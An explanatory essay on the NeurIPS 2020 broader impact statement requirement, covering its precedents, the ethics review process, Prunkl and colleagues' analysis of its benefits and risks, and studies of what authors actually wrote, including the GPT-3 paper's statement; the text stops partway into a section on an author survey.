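# Broader impact requirements as a way to build ethics into machine learning research

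## What did NeurIPS require in 2020, and what were the precedents?

A broader impact statement is a passage in a research paper about the work's possible effects on society. In 2020 the Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest conferences in machine learning, required one with every submission. The organisers wanted researchers to consider the benefits of their methods, possible malicious uses, and what happens when a system fails. In 2021 NeurIPS replaced the requirement with a checklist, as Ashurst, Hine and colleagues recount in *AI Ethics Statements* (2021).

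*Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021), written by a mostly philosophical and technical group at Oxford, is the fullest analysis of the rule. It treats the rule as a case of community-based governance, meaning rules that a research community sets for itself, and discusses what good such a rule might do and how it could go wrong.

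A conference can impose a rule like this because computer scientists need conferences. Narayanan and Zevenbergen explain in *No Encore for Encore?* that the field's most prestigious work appears in conference proceedings rather than journals, and that each conference picks a new committee to do the peer review. NeurIPS accepted only 25.6% of submissions in 2021, according to *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021). Brent Hecht, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued in Quartz's *Computer scientists will enforce rules for AI ethics* that because publications directly affect careers, changing what papers must contain could change the direction of research.

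### The 2018 proposal

Hecht had been making that argument for a while. He chaired the Future of Computing Academy, a group of younger researchers within the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest scientific computing society. In March 2018, he and eleven colleagues posted a proposal online, now available as Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues (2021), *It's Time to Do Something*.

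They complained that computing papers and grant applications describe the good a technology will do and leave out the harm. They compared this to a medical literature that covered only the benefits of treatments and ignored the side effects. For instance, researchers who automate part of a job write about sparing people time-consuming tasks but don't mention the people who may lose the job.

Hecht and colleagues proposed that researchers use their existing power as reviewers to require every paper and grant application to discuss all reasonable impacts, negative as well as positive, with citations. The requirement depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable", and they offered only a rough starting test, which was that authors should address any harm relevant to their paper that has received significant press coverage. They also asked reviewers to be lenient until the field had developed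 standards.

Under the group's proposal, reviewers could reject a paper for incomplete disclosure, but not because the work was harmful. In one of the group's examples, a paper predicts illness from people's social media behaviour and advertises earlier diagnosis. If it ignored privacy, security and discrimination, reviewers would reject it for misrepresenting its impact. The group thought conferences should publish even a paper whose authors and reviewers agreed that it would do more harm than good. However, it thought grant reviewers should be very critical of such projects, and a researcher who kept choosing them should find it harder to get a job or tenure.

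They expected the objection that nobody can foresee every use of a technology. They answered that researchers already make such forecasts whenever they promise benefits, and that some harms, such as job losses from driverless vehicles, had been obvious for years. This seems right for applied work, but it applies less well to a theorem whose authors promise no particular benefit. They also conceded that some authors would paste in boilerplate, but thought this was still better than saying nothing.

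*The ethics of computer science* (Gibney, 2018), an interview with Hecht for *Nature*, called the proposal controversial. Axios' *Confronting demons of the computer age* (2018) reported a long, combative thread on the forum Hacker News, where one commenter wrote that engineers "are not philosophers" and lack the tools for the role. Zhedong Zheng, a doctoral student working on software that tracks people across cameras, told Axios that researchers cannot stop bad actors from using new technology. Jack Clark, then at OpenAI, called the reluctance to engage with such questions a shocking abdication of responsibility. Joseph Redmon, who had built a well-known object-detection system, had begun to write about possible harm in his own papers after a member of the military approached him at a conference, excited about using his algorithm on drone footage. The proposal was not binding, and the academy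 had put it forward to start a discussion.

### The rule and its guidance

NeurIPS acted on the idea two years later. Its *Call For Papers* (2020) asked authors for "a statement of the potential broader impact of their work". The statement had to cover ethical aspects and "future societal consequences", and discuss good outcomes as well as bad. It did not count towards the limit of eight content pages, so it took authors time to write but did not reduce the space for their results.

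NeurIPS (2020) set out the exemption in a separate list of answers to authors' questions. Authors whose work was "very theoretical", or so general that they foresaw no particular application, could write that a discussion of broader impact was not applicable. They still had to say so in the paper, and the organisers supplied a sentence for this: "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence".

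In the call, the chairs reserved the right to reject a paper on ethical grounds "regardless of scientific quality or contribution", for example if its methods, applications or data reinforced unfair bias or had harm as a primary purpose. But in the answers to authors, the organisers promised not to reject any paper solely on the basis of its broader impact section, though reviewers would check whether the section was adequate. The two positions are compatible if a paper could be rejected for harmful research but not solely for a poor impact statement.

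Jessica Hullman (2020), in *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment*, read the rules roughly this way and noticed that they could discourage candor. A reviewer might miss an ethical problem until the statement disclosed it, and might then raise a concern that led to rejection. An author who knew of a risk that reviewers were unlikely to spot would therefore be slightly safer not mentioning it. The 2018 proposal also called for disclosure but created the opposite incentive, since disclosing risks protected a paper from the rejection that omitting them could bring.

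NeurIPS also changed when the statements were due. In February 2020 the conference's communications chair, Michael Littman, told VentureBeat that they would appear only in the final versions of accepted papers, to avoid compromising anonymous review (*NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact*, 2020). By the summer the organisers wanted them in submissions too. The review form in NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020) included a question on whether the authors had adequately addressed broader impact, with the answers yes, no and only partially. About 9% of submissions lacked the section. The program chairs, whose report Hullman quotes at length, rejected none of them for the omission but required a statement in the final version of every accepted paper.

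NeurIPS offered little guidance of its own on how to write a broader impact statement. Its answers to authors contained a few template phrases, one example paper, and links to the 2018 proposal, a blog post by Hecht, and a post from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. Hecht advised reviewers to judge how rigorously authors disclosed their impacts, not the impacts themselves. The Centre's post was an unofficial guide to writing the statement. *Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) lists the guide's seven authors, five of whom (Ashurst, Anderljung, Prunkl, Leike and Dafoe) later wrote the Oxford analysis with Helena Webb. These five had helped researchers comply with the rule, so their later doubts about it are harder to attribute to hostility.

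### The ethics review

The second question on the review form was about the work itself. A reviewer who saw a potential ethical concern raised an ethics flag, which was not supposed to affect the paper's score. The paper went to a separate ethics review if the area chair, who oversees the reviewers of a group of papers, shared the concern and the technical reviews were strong. The program chairs had invited 22 ethics reviewers with expertise in areas such as AI policy and fairness, and Iason Gabriel chaired the ethics review pilot.

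Thirteen papers reached ethics review, roughly one in seven hundred of the more than 9,000 submissions that Abuhamad and Rheault report. The conference rejected four of the thirteen on ethical grounds and accepted seven on conditions. Prunkl and colleagues give these figures, which match the program chairs' own report. The chairs don't give an outcome for the other two papers, which presumably passed without conditions.

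The conditions varied. Some authors had to rewrite the broader impact statement thoroughly, with a clearer discussion of risks and how to reduce them. Others had to change the research, for instance by removing a problematic dataset. Requiring a rewrite made the statement's quality a condition of publication, which is in tension with the promise that no paper would be rejected solely because of its statement.

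Restricting the review to technically strong papers saved labour. It also meant that the authors of a weak paper with an ethical problem got no expert advice about the problem and remained free to submit the work elsewhere. (The organisers dropped the restriction the following year.)

The program chairs considered the review a success and praised the quality of the assessments. *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on a computer science blog, could not identify the criteria behind the four rejections. It suggested that authors may have violated professional ethics or relied on biased data, but saw a fine line between rejecting a paper for such reasons and rejecting it because one dislikes its results or research questions.

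### Older forms of oversight

Other institutions had been asking researchers about the consequences of their work for decades. Prunkl and colleagues compared the NeurIPS rule with the requirements of three of these institutions on four points. They define narrow impacts as those of the research process itself, such as harm to study participants, while broad impacts include the possible effects of later applications.

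| | Research covered | Impacts | Positive or negative | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2020 | All but very theoretical work | Broad | Both | Late |
| Institutional review boards | Studies on human subjects | Narrow | Both | Early |
| ACM conferences | Varies | Narrow | Both | Late |
| Research funders | All | Broad | Mainly positive | Early |

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee at a research institution that must approve studies on human subjects before they begin. Researchers describe the risks to participants and propose ways to reduce them. Surveys suggest that most people who deal with IRBs find them useful and necessary, but the boards' decisions vary a great deal. Prunkl and colleagues cite studies of this variation going back to 1982, including work on projects that needed approval from several boards. Conference reviewers reading a paragraph about an algorithm's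 future effects would probably not agree more often than IRBs do, because IRBs have a fairly well-defined question to answer.

Several ACM conferences on networking and measurement go further by requiring prior IRB approval for research on users or their data, and the committee may then make its own ethical assessment. The hardest test of this arrangement came in 2015 at SIGCOMM, a leading networking conference, with a paper on measuring internet censorship. *Encore* (Burnett and Feamster, 2015) describes a system that works through other people's browsers. A website owner adds one line of code to a page, and the code makes each visitor's browser invisibly try to load something, such as an image, from a site that a government may be blocking. The code then reports whether the attempt succeeded. The visitors had not consented to this. Narayanan and Zevenbergen report that the system collected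 measurements from 88,260 internet addresses in 170 countries, including China and Iran, over seven months.

The SIGCOMM committee worried that users could face repercussions for requesting a banned page in a country without due process, and that most of them would have refused if asked. But the authors had consulted their IRBs, which had not flagged the research as unethical, and the networking community had no accepted rules for such experiments. After heated debate, the committee published the paper under a statement, the first of its kind at SIGCOMM, that it endorsed neither the technique nor the experiments. Prunkl and colleagues conclude that peer oversight suffers where the peers have not yet agreed on the norms, and machine learning researchers plainly had not agreed on them in 2020.

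Narayanan and Zevenbergen had further doubts about such committees. Their members are technical experts who rarely know much about research ethics, and they disband after each conference, so they don't pass on what they learned from hard cases. The pool of ethics reviewers at NeurIPS partly addressed the first problem. Late review is harder to fix. The browsers had already made their requests by the time the SIGCOMM committee read the paper. Late review should matter less when harm would come from later uses of a published method, because reviewers can still keep the method from being published. But the NeurIPS call let authors post their papers publicly before review, which left little of that advantage.

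Research funders ask about broader impacts early, when a project can still change. The US National Science Foundation, for example, judges grant applications on two criteria, one of which is "broader impacts". But funders tend to ask about public benefit, and applicants who want the money have little reason to mention harm.

One British experiment asked grant applicants about harm. Nanoscience researchers seeking funding from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had to submit a register of potential environmental, health and societal impacts, along with any ethical concerns. Owen and Goldberg, whose study Prunkl and colleagues recount, found that very few applicants wrote about environmental impacts and none about future effects on society. Most listed relatively minor risks such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had no guidance on which assessment methods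 to use, or how, and felt "out of their depth". Those who did discuss larger effects had brought in people from other fields. This is probably the closest precedent for what NeurIPS did, though NeurIPS authors faced the question at submission, when the research was already done.

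## What benefits and harms did Prunkl and colleagues expect?

Prunkl and colleagues wanted to identify the risks of the NeurIPS requirement, suggest ways to reduce them, and help the field judge such requirements. They were not trying to persuade other conferences to adopt one. They wrote that success was "by no means guaranteed" and would take a lot of work. They thought a conference should adopt or keep a broader impact requirement only if the benefits outweigh the risks and burdens. They left open whether a more powerful form of governance would make the requirement unnecessary, but they did not consider its problems insurmountable.

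Suppose three researchers find a way to train image-generation models with a tenth of the usual computing power. They test it on public collections of photographs of faces and bedrooms, with no product in mind. One of them works for a company that sells photo-editing software. Other people could use the method to make artificial X-rays for training diagnostic software, or to fake photographs of a politician.

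### Four benefits

The first benefit Prunkl and colleagues expect is that researchers will better anticipate the effects of their work. They know things about their methods that an outsider would struggle to work out, such as what else a method could do and where it fails. For example, researchers who build a model that generates faces may have noticed that it draws older faces badly because their dataset contains few of them. A broader impact statement gives them a reason to write this down.

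The requirement may also bring out information about risks sooner. Regulation tends to arrive long after a disruptive technology does, a delay known as the pacing problem. A warning published with the research gives people more time to evaluate a risk and act on it. A legislator's adviser who learned from the paper that fakes would soon take far less computing power to make could start work on a law before fakes became common.

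For this to work, somebody has to read the paper, or collect the warnings from thousands of papers, and a conference rule doesn't provide anyone to do that. The head start may also be short. Deborah Raji, then a fellow at the AI Now Institute, told VentureBeat that she supported the rule because industry turned machine learning research into products so quickly. That speed makes warnings more urgent but leaves regulators less time to use them.

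Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, described a deeper difficulty, drawing on a 1982 work by Collingridge. People can easily change a technology early in its life, but they cannot yet predict its social consequences, and by the time they can see them, change has become slow and expensive. If Collingridge was right, researchers writing an impact statement must forecast consequences when forecasts are least reliable. The problem seems less severe for existing harms that a new method makes easier to cause. People were faking photographs long before 2020, and researchers whose method could help with this would need little foresight to see it.

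Anticipating harms lets people act on them. The researchers could work on a tool that detects their method's output, or turn to a different project. Policymakers could try to prevent a harm instead of responding after it happens, and the public could put pressure on companies.

Writing impact statements could make researchers more reflective and more aware of consequences, even if nobody acts on a particular statement. Authors who have to think about consequences every year may start to choose their projects differently, and Prunkl and colleagues hoped this would eventually produce a generation of researchers used to doing so. Jack Poulson, founder of the watchdog Tech Inquiry, saw value "even in getting people to think about these things", according to a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI*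 (2020) also backed the rule as an incentive to reflect. The institute wanted authors to examine their work sincerely and not just to avoid rejection, but a submission rule can only guarantee that they write something.

The last benefit is coordination. If fifty papers on image generation all name fakes as a risk, policymakers can cite a consensus. If researchers disagree about whether detection tools will keep up, they know what they need to discuss. Specialists from other fields may also spot a problem worth studying. Prunkl and colleagues add that Owen and Goldberg's experiment with nanoscience applicants offers some evidence that such requirements increase outreach and interdisciplinary work.

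These four categories closely follow a framework from the research council behind that experiment, in which scientists are meant to anticipate, reflect, engage and act. Reflection is probably the easiest to achieve, since the author only has to take the task seriously. The other benefits mostly depend on accurate statements and on readers who use them.

### Six harms

The most obvious risk is that impact statements will be poor. The three researchers might write that their method will help medicine and the arts and that, like any technology, somebody could misuse it, which is true but uninformative. They might also speculate wildly about the collapse of democracy. Prunkl and colleagues noted that several NeurIPS referees had already complained on social media about the quality of the statements.

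Weak statements could do harm beyond the papers that contain them. If a paragraph counts as an ethical assessment, researchers may conclude that a paragraph is enough, and shallow assessments may become more common than careful studies. Soon after NeurIPS announced the rule, Roger Grosse, a machine learning researcher at the University of Toronto, complained that it would "lead to trivialization of important issues", as VentureBeat reported. Prunkl and colleagues compare the rule to making ethicists state whether a computationally feasible method exists for implementing their idea of fairness, which would seem odd.

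Prunkl and colleagues worried that statements could give readers a false sense of security by overstating benefits or leaving out risks. An engineer at a hospital, for example, might read that a new method is useful for medicine and assume that somebody had tested it on medical images. Gordon Seidoh Worley was more relaxed, and in a comment on a forum post by Ofer (2020), *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, he called the rule a small win that at worst would add some fluff to papers. Whether he is right depends on whether readers rely on that fluff.

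The rule could also make machine learning researchers resent responsible research in general. Some scientists had found the US National Science Foundation's impact criterion burdensome or confusing.

Organisers may also send unintended messages. Asking authors for the assessment may imply that individual technical researchers are the best judges of their own work, when reducing harm takes many people. Asking for it in a separate section may imply that ethics is a formality to complete at the end.

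### The withdrawal of "Pathways to Impact"

Prunkl and colleagues supported the point about separate sections with the example of the national funder UK Research and Innovation (UKRI). Since 2009, applicants to the British research councils had attached a two-page plan, called "Pathways to Impact", describing how they would engage people outside academia. According to the University of Manchester's *Changes to UKRI Pathways to Impact*, they also wrote a summary of up to 4,000 characters on who would benefit and how. UKRI dropped both documents from 1 March 2020, less than two weeks after NeurIPS announced its own rule. Prunkl and colleagues explain that UKRI wanted applicants to build impact into the proposal itself.

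UKRI had other reasons too. It wanted a more efficient application process, Anne Sofie Laegran reported in *UKRI: Impact is core to the research application process*. The University of Westminster's *What we know about changes to Impact in UKRI proposals* repeated the explanation that the government had pushed the change through to cut bureaucracy. So the withdrawal is weaker evidence about separate statements than Prunkl and colleagues suggest. The tick-box problem still seems to have been real. The Institute of Development Studies said that very few academics would miss the statements and that applicants had too often wasted the chance to reflect.

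Dropping the form left some applicants unsure what to do instead. In January 2022, UKRI began a consultation on impact in applications. UKRI ruled out bringing the form back, but acknowledged that researchers regularly asked how they should address impact.

NeurIPS could not simply copy UKRI's solution, because the author of a finished paper can only move the discussion to a different page.

### Polarisation

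Prunkl and colleagues also feared that the rule would divide researchers along political or institutional lines, or by their access to resources. An argument in December 2020 gave some support to the fear of a political divide. Pedro Domingos, a retired computer science professor at the University of Washington, tweeted that it was alarming that NeurIPS was rejecting papers after ethics reviews, and asked how the conference would guard against ideological bias, GeekWire reported. In The Spectator's *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence* (2020), he complained that even a paper on speeding up an algorithm now needed a section on its "social goods and evils". He added that machine learning algorithms could no more be racist or sexist than the formula y = ax + b.

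In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, the statistician Andrew Gelman (2020) replied that if x is biased, then ax + b will be biased too. People choose an algorithm's structure and inputs, so it already reflects human and political decisions. Gelman still thought Domingos was half right, because attempts to remove bias can make matters worse.

Domingos overlooked that a paper on speeding up an algorithm could fall under the exemption for work too general to have a foreseeable application. One problem with the exemption is that general methods are not always neutral. Boyarskaya and colleagues give the example of software that was built to judge the sentiment of product reviews and that others later used to predict suicidal intent. But the original developers probably would not have predicted that use even if they had written a paragraph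 on broader impact.

Domingos's question about ideological bias deserved a better answer than it got. Rumman Chowdhury, formerly Accenture's head of responsible AI, replied that people like Domingos lacked skills in qualitative work, and that such work has its own rigour. That may be true, but outsiders could not tell what criteria were used for the four rejections, so they could not check for bias. Like Domingos, Prunkl and colleagues wanted a more transparent process.

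The argument soon moved on to the conference's change of name and the departure of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru from Google, so the rule was not its only cause. But it was not an isolated case. Greene, Dhurandhar and Shmueli (2022), in *Atomist or Holist?*, describe a wider debate over impact statements and ethics reviews that sometimes descended into name-calling.

### Seven causes

Prunkl and colleagues trace the harms to seven causes, and the image-generation researchers could run into all of them. One is that impacts are hard to predict. The researchers' method works on any image, so its effects depend on what thousands of strangers do with it, and even social scientists who specialise in such forecasts struggle with them. Another is that the field has no established practice, so the researchers may not know whether to estimate how likely fakes are or just mention them. Without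 training or guidance, they will probably write something vague, and if reviewers accept it, later researchers will learn that vague statements are good enough.

Researchers don't know what the impact statement is for. If NeurIPS wants to warn policymakers, researchers should write plainly about fakes. If it wants to catch unethical research, they have a reason to write a defence of their work. If it only wants them to reflect, it's unclear why they have to publish the result.

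Hullman, who does not publish at NeurIPS, went to several of its workshops in 2020 to find out what the organisers intended. As she understood it, they had four aims: to give researchers practice in thinking about ethics, to make papers more balanced, to help authors find research that could reduce harm, and to collect data on how researchers respond to an ethics prompt. She couldn't tell whether the organisers valued reflection for its own sake or mainly wanted disclosures that would help others judge which technologies to pursue. Advocates repeatedly called the rule a big experiment, which she thought was honest but unlikely to build trust.

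In the organisers' defence, Michael Littman had told VentureBeat at the outset that the norms were not yet well established and would develop over several conferences. Hullman acknowledged that it might be too early to expect a clear objective, and that the confusion had made her read more about machine learning ethics.

An opaque review process makes the uncertainty worse. Authors who don't know how reviewers will use an impact statement may suspect political prejudice, which feeds resentment and polarisation. Researchers are also short of time near the deadline. They can run another experiment or improve a paragraph that hardly affects acceptance, and most would choose the experiment.

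The last two causes distort what authors write even when they have time. The researcher at the photo-editing company may prefer to discuss a minor risk, such as the electricity that training uses, because the employer has commercial and legal reasons to play down fakes. The other two have no such employer, but they like their method and want others to like it. Motivated reasoning can lead them to leave out or understate a risk without meaning to mislead. These pressures are the most likely source of false security, because the resulting statement can look thorough.

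### Remedies and their tensions

Prunkl and colleagues offer four groups of suggestions, which they call tentative:

- **Transparency.** Organisers should explain the purpose of the statement, the length and scope they expect, and how it affects acceptance. They should also set benchmarks for assessing it.
- **Guidance.** Authors should get example statements, training and access to ethics experts. Reviewers need guidance too.
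- **Incentives.** Conferences could review the statements, bring in outside experts, award prizes for good ones, and encourage authors to cite them.
- **Deliberation.** Organisers should collect feedback, publish data and debate the rule's future in public. The community should also look for ways to reduce the legal and reputational costs of candour.

Prunkl and colleagues recognise that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate, while too little guidance leads to poor statements. For example, researchers given a model statement about image generation could change a few nouns and submit it. Partnership on AI's *A Culture of Ethical AI* recommends that conference organisers mix prescriptive and reflexive measures. Organisers could prescribe questions, such as who could be hurt if the method fails, and leave the answers open. Authors could still write boilerplate, but it would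 have to address those questions.

Giving authors an incentive to write good statements is harder. Prunkl and colleagues encourage conferences to include the statements in peer review, and perhaps to reject papers whose statements are unsatisfactory. They also insist that the assessors be qualified. If the 22 ethics reviewers of 2020 had assessed every statement, each would have had over 400 to read. If ordinary reviewers assessed them instead, people without training in social analysis would be judging one another's social analysis. Outside experts could review only the riskiest papers, but then most authors would have little more incentive than before.

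Higher stakes may also change what authors write. One commenter on Ofer's post predicted trouble from Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to lose its value once people aim for it. Authors who need a good mark will learn which risks reviewers like to see. A prize for candour is also unlikely to ease the photo-editing company's legal concerns. Prunkl and colleagues recognise the legal problem but propose only that the community discuss it with those involved.

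The call for deliberation is easier to accept. Srikumar and colleagues endorsed it in *Advancing ethics review practices in AI research* (2022). They also asked for more experiments with ethics review, more research on its effects, and venues where people from outside the field could take part.

### Should researchers write the statements at all?

All of these remedies assume that researchers are the right people to assess their own papers. According to Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020), Grosse disagreed, arguing that predicting the impact of AI requires expertise and that professional researchers and organisations should do it. Joseph Redmon replied that "it's hard and other people can do it for us" was a bad argument. Raji called the view that only specialists should evaluate a model "a misunderstanding of your responsibility as a researcher",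 though she conceded that her own education had not given her a vocabulary for such questions.

These replies establish that researchers have some responsibility for the effects of their work, but not that they are competent to assess those effects. A better answer to Grosse is to divide the work. The three researchers can explain what their method makes possible and where it fails, and social scientists can work out who would be harmed. Prunkl and colleagues base their case for authors' expertise on knowledge of applications and technical limits. That supports giving researchers the first task, but NeurIPS also asked them to describe societal consequences.

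Hullman (2024) returned to the question about three years later in *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*. She saw a contradiction in saying that consequences take careful reflection to see while expecting people who have never considered them to describe them well. Her collaborator Priyanka Nanayakkara pointed out the premise behind the rule, that authors are uniquely placed to comment on harms before anyone deploys their work. Hullman agreed that authors know the details better than most critics, but thought their lack of training and their incentives mattered more.

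Hullman proposed that authors cite existing critical research in the related work section, and add their own thoughts only where that research leaves a gap. Authors already know how to cite, and they expect reviewers to object when they miss something relevant. A commenter thought this would make things worse. Authors would cite any critical paper they could find before the deadline, even for new methods that nobody had criticised yet, and critics would rush to write the paper that everyone cites. The commenter argued that vacuous statements at least only waste time. Hullman replied that authors whose work is low-risk could presumably still decline to discuss impacts, and she was less pessimistic about the rest. Her proposal seems most useful for familiar risks such as faked photographs, and least useful for a danger that only the authors have noticed.

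Another objection is that authors have an interest in the outcome, which training would not remove. Their statements can still be useful, but they are better evidence that a risk exists than that it doesn't. If the employee of the photo-editing company writes that the new method makes convincing fakes easy, readers have good reason to believe it, because the employee would rather not have said so. Readers learn very little from a statement that doesn't mention fakes.

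Another complaint was that authors write the statement when the research is over. Maria Skoularidou, a doctoral student at Cambridge, suggested that it might still help them realise whether their work was worth submitting. Grosse asked for an example of a paper that someone should withhold for this reason, and Redmon replied that he had stopped doing computer vision research because he could no longer ignore its military uses and its effects on privacy. His case shows that reflection can change what a researcher does, but he decided without having to write a statement, so it doesn't show that requiring one would have the same effect. The rule might work better on the next project, if authors who expect to write a statement start thinking about it earlier. Hullman hoped her proposal would have a similar effect, because authors often write the related work section first, but she doubted that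 it would make much difference in many cases.

The commenter who attacked her proposal also suggested testing whether statements achieve anything by exempting a random half of NeurIPS papers and comparing the two groups' effects on society a year later. Those effects would be very hard to measure. It would be easier to check whether researchers who had to write a statement changed their next project or released their code with more safeguards.

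## What did authors write when a statement was required?

The evidence on NeurIPS's 2020 rule comes from researchers who read the statements or surveyed authors, because NeurIPS never exempted a random half of its papers for comparison. The best year to study is 2020, when every accepted paper had to include a statement. In 2021, NeurIPS only encouraged statements (Eliassi-Rad et al., 2022), so reluctant authors could leave them out.

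Ashurst and colleagues released a dataset of the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. Accepted papers were about a fifth of submissions, so the dataset leaves out what most authors wrote. The statements are also final versions, including some that authors rewrote because ethics reviewers required it.

### Opting out

Some authors opted out, writing only that a discussion of broader impact did not apply to their paper. To count these opt-outs, Ashurst and colleagues assumed that anyone who wrote more than 60 words had attempted a discussion, and they sorted the 361 shorter statements by hand. Some were easy to sort, such as those that consisted only of "Not applicable", but 74 were ambiguous. For instance, some authors implied that the requirement did not apply to them and then mentioned real-world applications, and others wrote that their method "brings risk" without elaborating.

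Ashurst and colleagues counted 45 of the 74 ambiguous statements as opt-outs, for a total of 185, or 10% of papers. These judgement calls make little difference, since counting none of the 74 would lower the figure to 7% and counting all of them would raise it to 11%. The 60-word assumption is a little riskier, because an author can easily take 80 words to say that there is nothing to discuss.

The rate depended heavily on the subject:

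| Subject area | Papers | Opted out | Mean length in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 195 | 25% | 117 |
| Optimisation | 125 | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 283 | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 77 | 1% | 211 |

Theorists had explicit permission to opt out, but three-quarters of them wrote something anyway. Ashurst and colleagues take this as a sign of engagement. Authors may also have been cautious, since they didn't know how a reviewer would react to "not applicable".

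The opt-out rate varied less by type of employer, at 11% for purely academic papers and 7% for purely industrial ones, though the second figure represents only eight papers. These rates don't tell us much about commercial pressure, because an author can avoid an awkward risk by writing about a different one instead of opting out. Nearly a third of the papers also had authors from both academia and industry, so company incentives could have affected many statements that academics helped to write.

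### Length and tone

The mean statement was 169 words, or about seven sentences, and the median was 138 words. NeurIPS had given authors a 191-word example, so they wrote roughly as much as the organisers had led them to expect.

Statements on natural language processing averaged 223 words, even excluding the longest one. Those on computer vision, the field Redmon had left on ethical grounds, averaged only 166. Statements averaged 182 words in papers whose authors all worked in the United States and 135 in papers whose authors all worked in China. Ashurst and colleagues say this gap may reflect different attitudes to ethics, but they also note that many authors in China had to write in a second language.

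Length is a poor measure of quality, so Ashurst and colleagues also tried to measure whether authors discussed good and bad effects equally. They counted synonyms listed in WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, leaving out any that were negated. The average statement contained 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", along with 1.3 of "strength" and 0.6 of "limitation".

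They call these counts a crude proxy. An author can describe a benefit, such as a method's potential to help in healthcare, without using any word on the list. The counts can also include words that don't describe impacts, since "positive" and "negative" are technical terms in machine learning, as in "false positive". A gap of one word per statement would not be convincing by itself, but people who read the statements also found that authors favoured positive impacts.

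### What the statements were about

Nanayakkara and colleagues read a sample of 300 statements and grouped their contents into themes (*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, 2021). Reading takes much longer than counting words, but a reader can recognise a benefit or a risk however the author phrases it. Bias came up in 24% of the sample, robustness and reliability in 21%, and privacy in 19%. The environment and interpretability (whether people can understand how a system reaches its outputs) each came up in 10%, and labour in 6%.

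Very few authors mentioned labour, even though Hecht and colleagues had used lost jobs as a main example of a harm that researchers could easily foresee. More wrote about robustness and interpretability, which are system properties that machine learning researchers already study. Authors seem to have written mostly about problems they had learned to recognise through work in their own field.

Nanayakkara and colleagues also looked at how specific authors were, how certain they were, and what they recommended for reducing harm. Some authors left out negative effects, some said there were none, and others mentioned them only briefly. Some discussed effects on their technical field but not on society.

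One problem was that authors interpreted the requirement differently. Ashurst and colleagues found that some considered only effects new to their paper, some considered only immediate effects, such as those within six months, and others wrote about reproducibility. Some may have confused the rule with the requirements of funders, who mostly ask about benefits. Others closely followed the four bullet points in the NeurIPS template. The differing interpretations fit Prunkl and colleagues' worry that authors would be confused if the requirement's purpose wasn't explained. The use of the template also suggests that authors will follow even minimal guidance.

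Boyarskaya and colleagues read 35 accepted papers that authors had posted online before the conference, and collected examples of good and bad practice in the impact statements. They did not report how common each practice was, and some authors may have changed their statements before publication.

Many of their bad examples concern responsibility. One group of authors wrote that whether their work did good or harm depended on "the motivation of the users". Others blamed biased data or engineers' mistakes, and did not ask whether the method itself made misuse easy. Some authors used the statement to promote their work, or argued that its benefits far outweighed its risks. One paper's authors admitted that their method might fail and confuse engineers, but were sure that "it will not bring about any negative ethical or societal consequences".

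Boyarskaya and colleagues attribute the same sentence to three of 35 papers. It describes the work as academic and free of foreseeable risks to "defense, security, and other sensitive fields". That is a lot of repetition for the rule's first year, when authors had few earlier statements to copy.

There were good examples too. Some authors admitted that they could not tell what the impact would be, or recommended working with experts in the relevant field. Sharma and Kaul pointed out that their work could hurt people who review and label data for a living through crowdsourcing sites. Pleiss and colleagues considered the risks of the remedy as well as the problem, and warned that people might rely too much on automated methods. The authors who blamed users' motivations also set a good example in the same statement by considering effects on researchers, engineers and society separately.

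### The GPT-3 statement

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown and colleagues, 2020) had by far the longest statement, at 4,337 words. In it, OpenAI introduced GPT-3, a language model that could perform many tasks after seeing only a few examples. The paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

Brown and colleagues focused on harms because they wanted to encourage others to study them. To assess misuse, they monitored forums where people discussed disinformation and computer fraud. They had seen a lot of talk about misuse after OpenAI released GPT-2, an earlier model, in 2019, but few experiments since then and no successful deployments. Professional threat analysts they consulted had not noticed any change among state-sponsored groups either. Brown and colleagues concluded that the threat from less skilled actors was not immediate, but suspected that researchers would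 eventually build models reliable enough to attract more interest from malicious actors.

They also tested the model for bias. For example, they gave it phrases such as "The detective was a" and measured whether a male or a female word was more likely to come next. A male word was more likely for 83% of 388 occupations. Describing the worker as "competent" nearly doubled the bias towards male words on their logarithmic scale, while "incompetent" barely changed it. In other tests, the model associated words such as "terrorism" with Islam more than with other religions. A shorter passage dealt with energy use. Even this statement didn't discuss how the model might affect the jobs of people who write for a living.

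In NeurIPS's published reviews of *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), all four reviewers praised the broader impact section. One thought it could have been a great NeurIPS paper on its own, and another wanted more of it in the main body. A third liked the analysis of bias but admitted they were not an expert on it. NeurIPS's meta-review, which summarises the case for acceptance, credits the paper with "a thorough job of addressing these concerns" about malicious actors. This seems too generous, because Brown and colleagues had investigated the concerns thoroughly but, for the most part, only hoped to work on solutions.

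OpenAI's statement shows how much a broader impact section can contain, but it is weaker evidence that the rule works, because OpenAI might well have published something similar without it. The company had been following misuse since 2019, and one reviewer saw the section as a response to criticism of the earlier model. Most authors also had no team like OpenAI's, in which Jack Clark led the analysis of ethical impacts and several others contributed, including one person on the threat analysis and another on fairness.

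### What authors thought of the task

Abuhamad and Rheault, of the company Element AI, surveyed researchers about the requirement. They shared an anonymous questionnaire through email lists, Slack channels and social media, and 50 people responded. About 37 of them had submitted a paper to NeurIPS.

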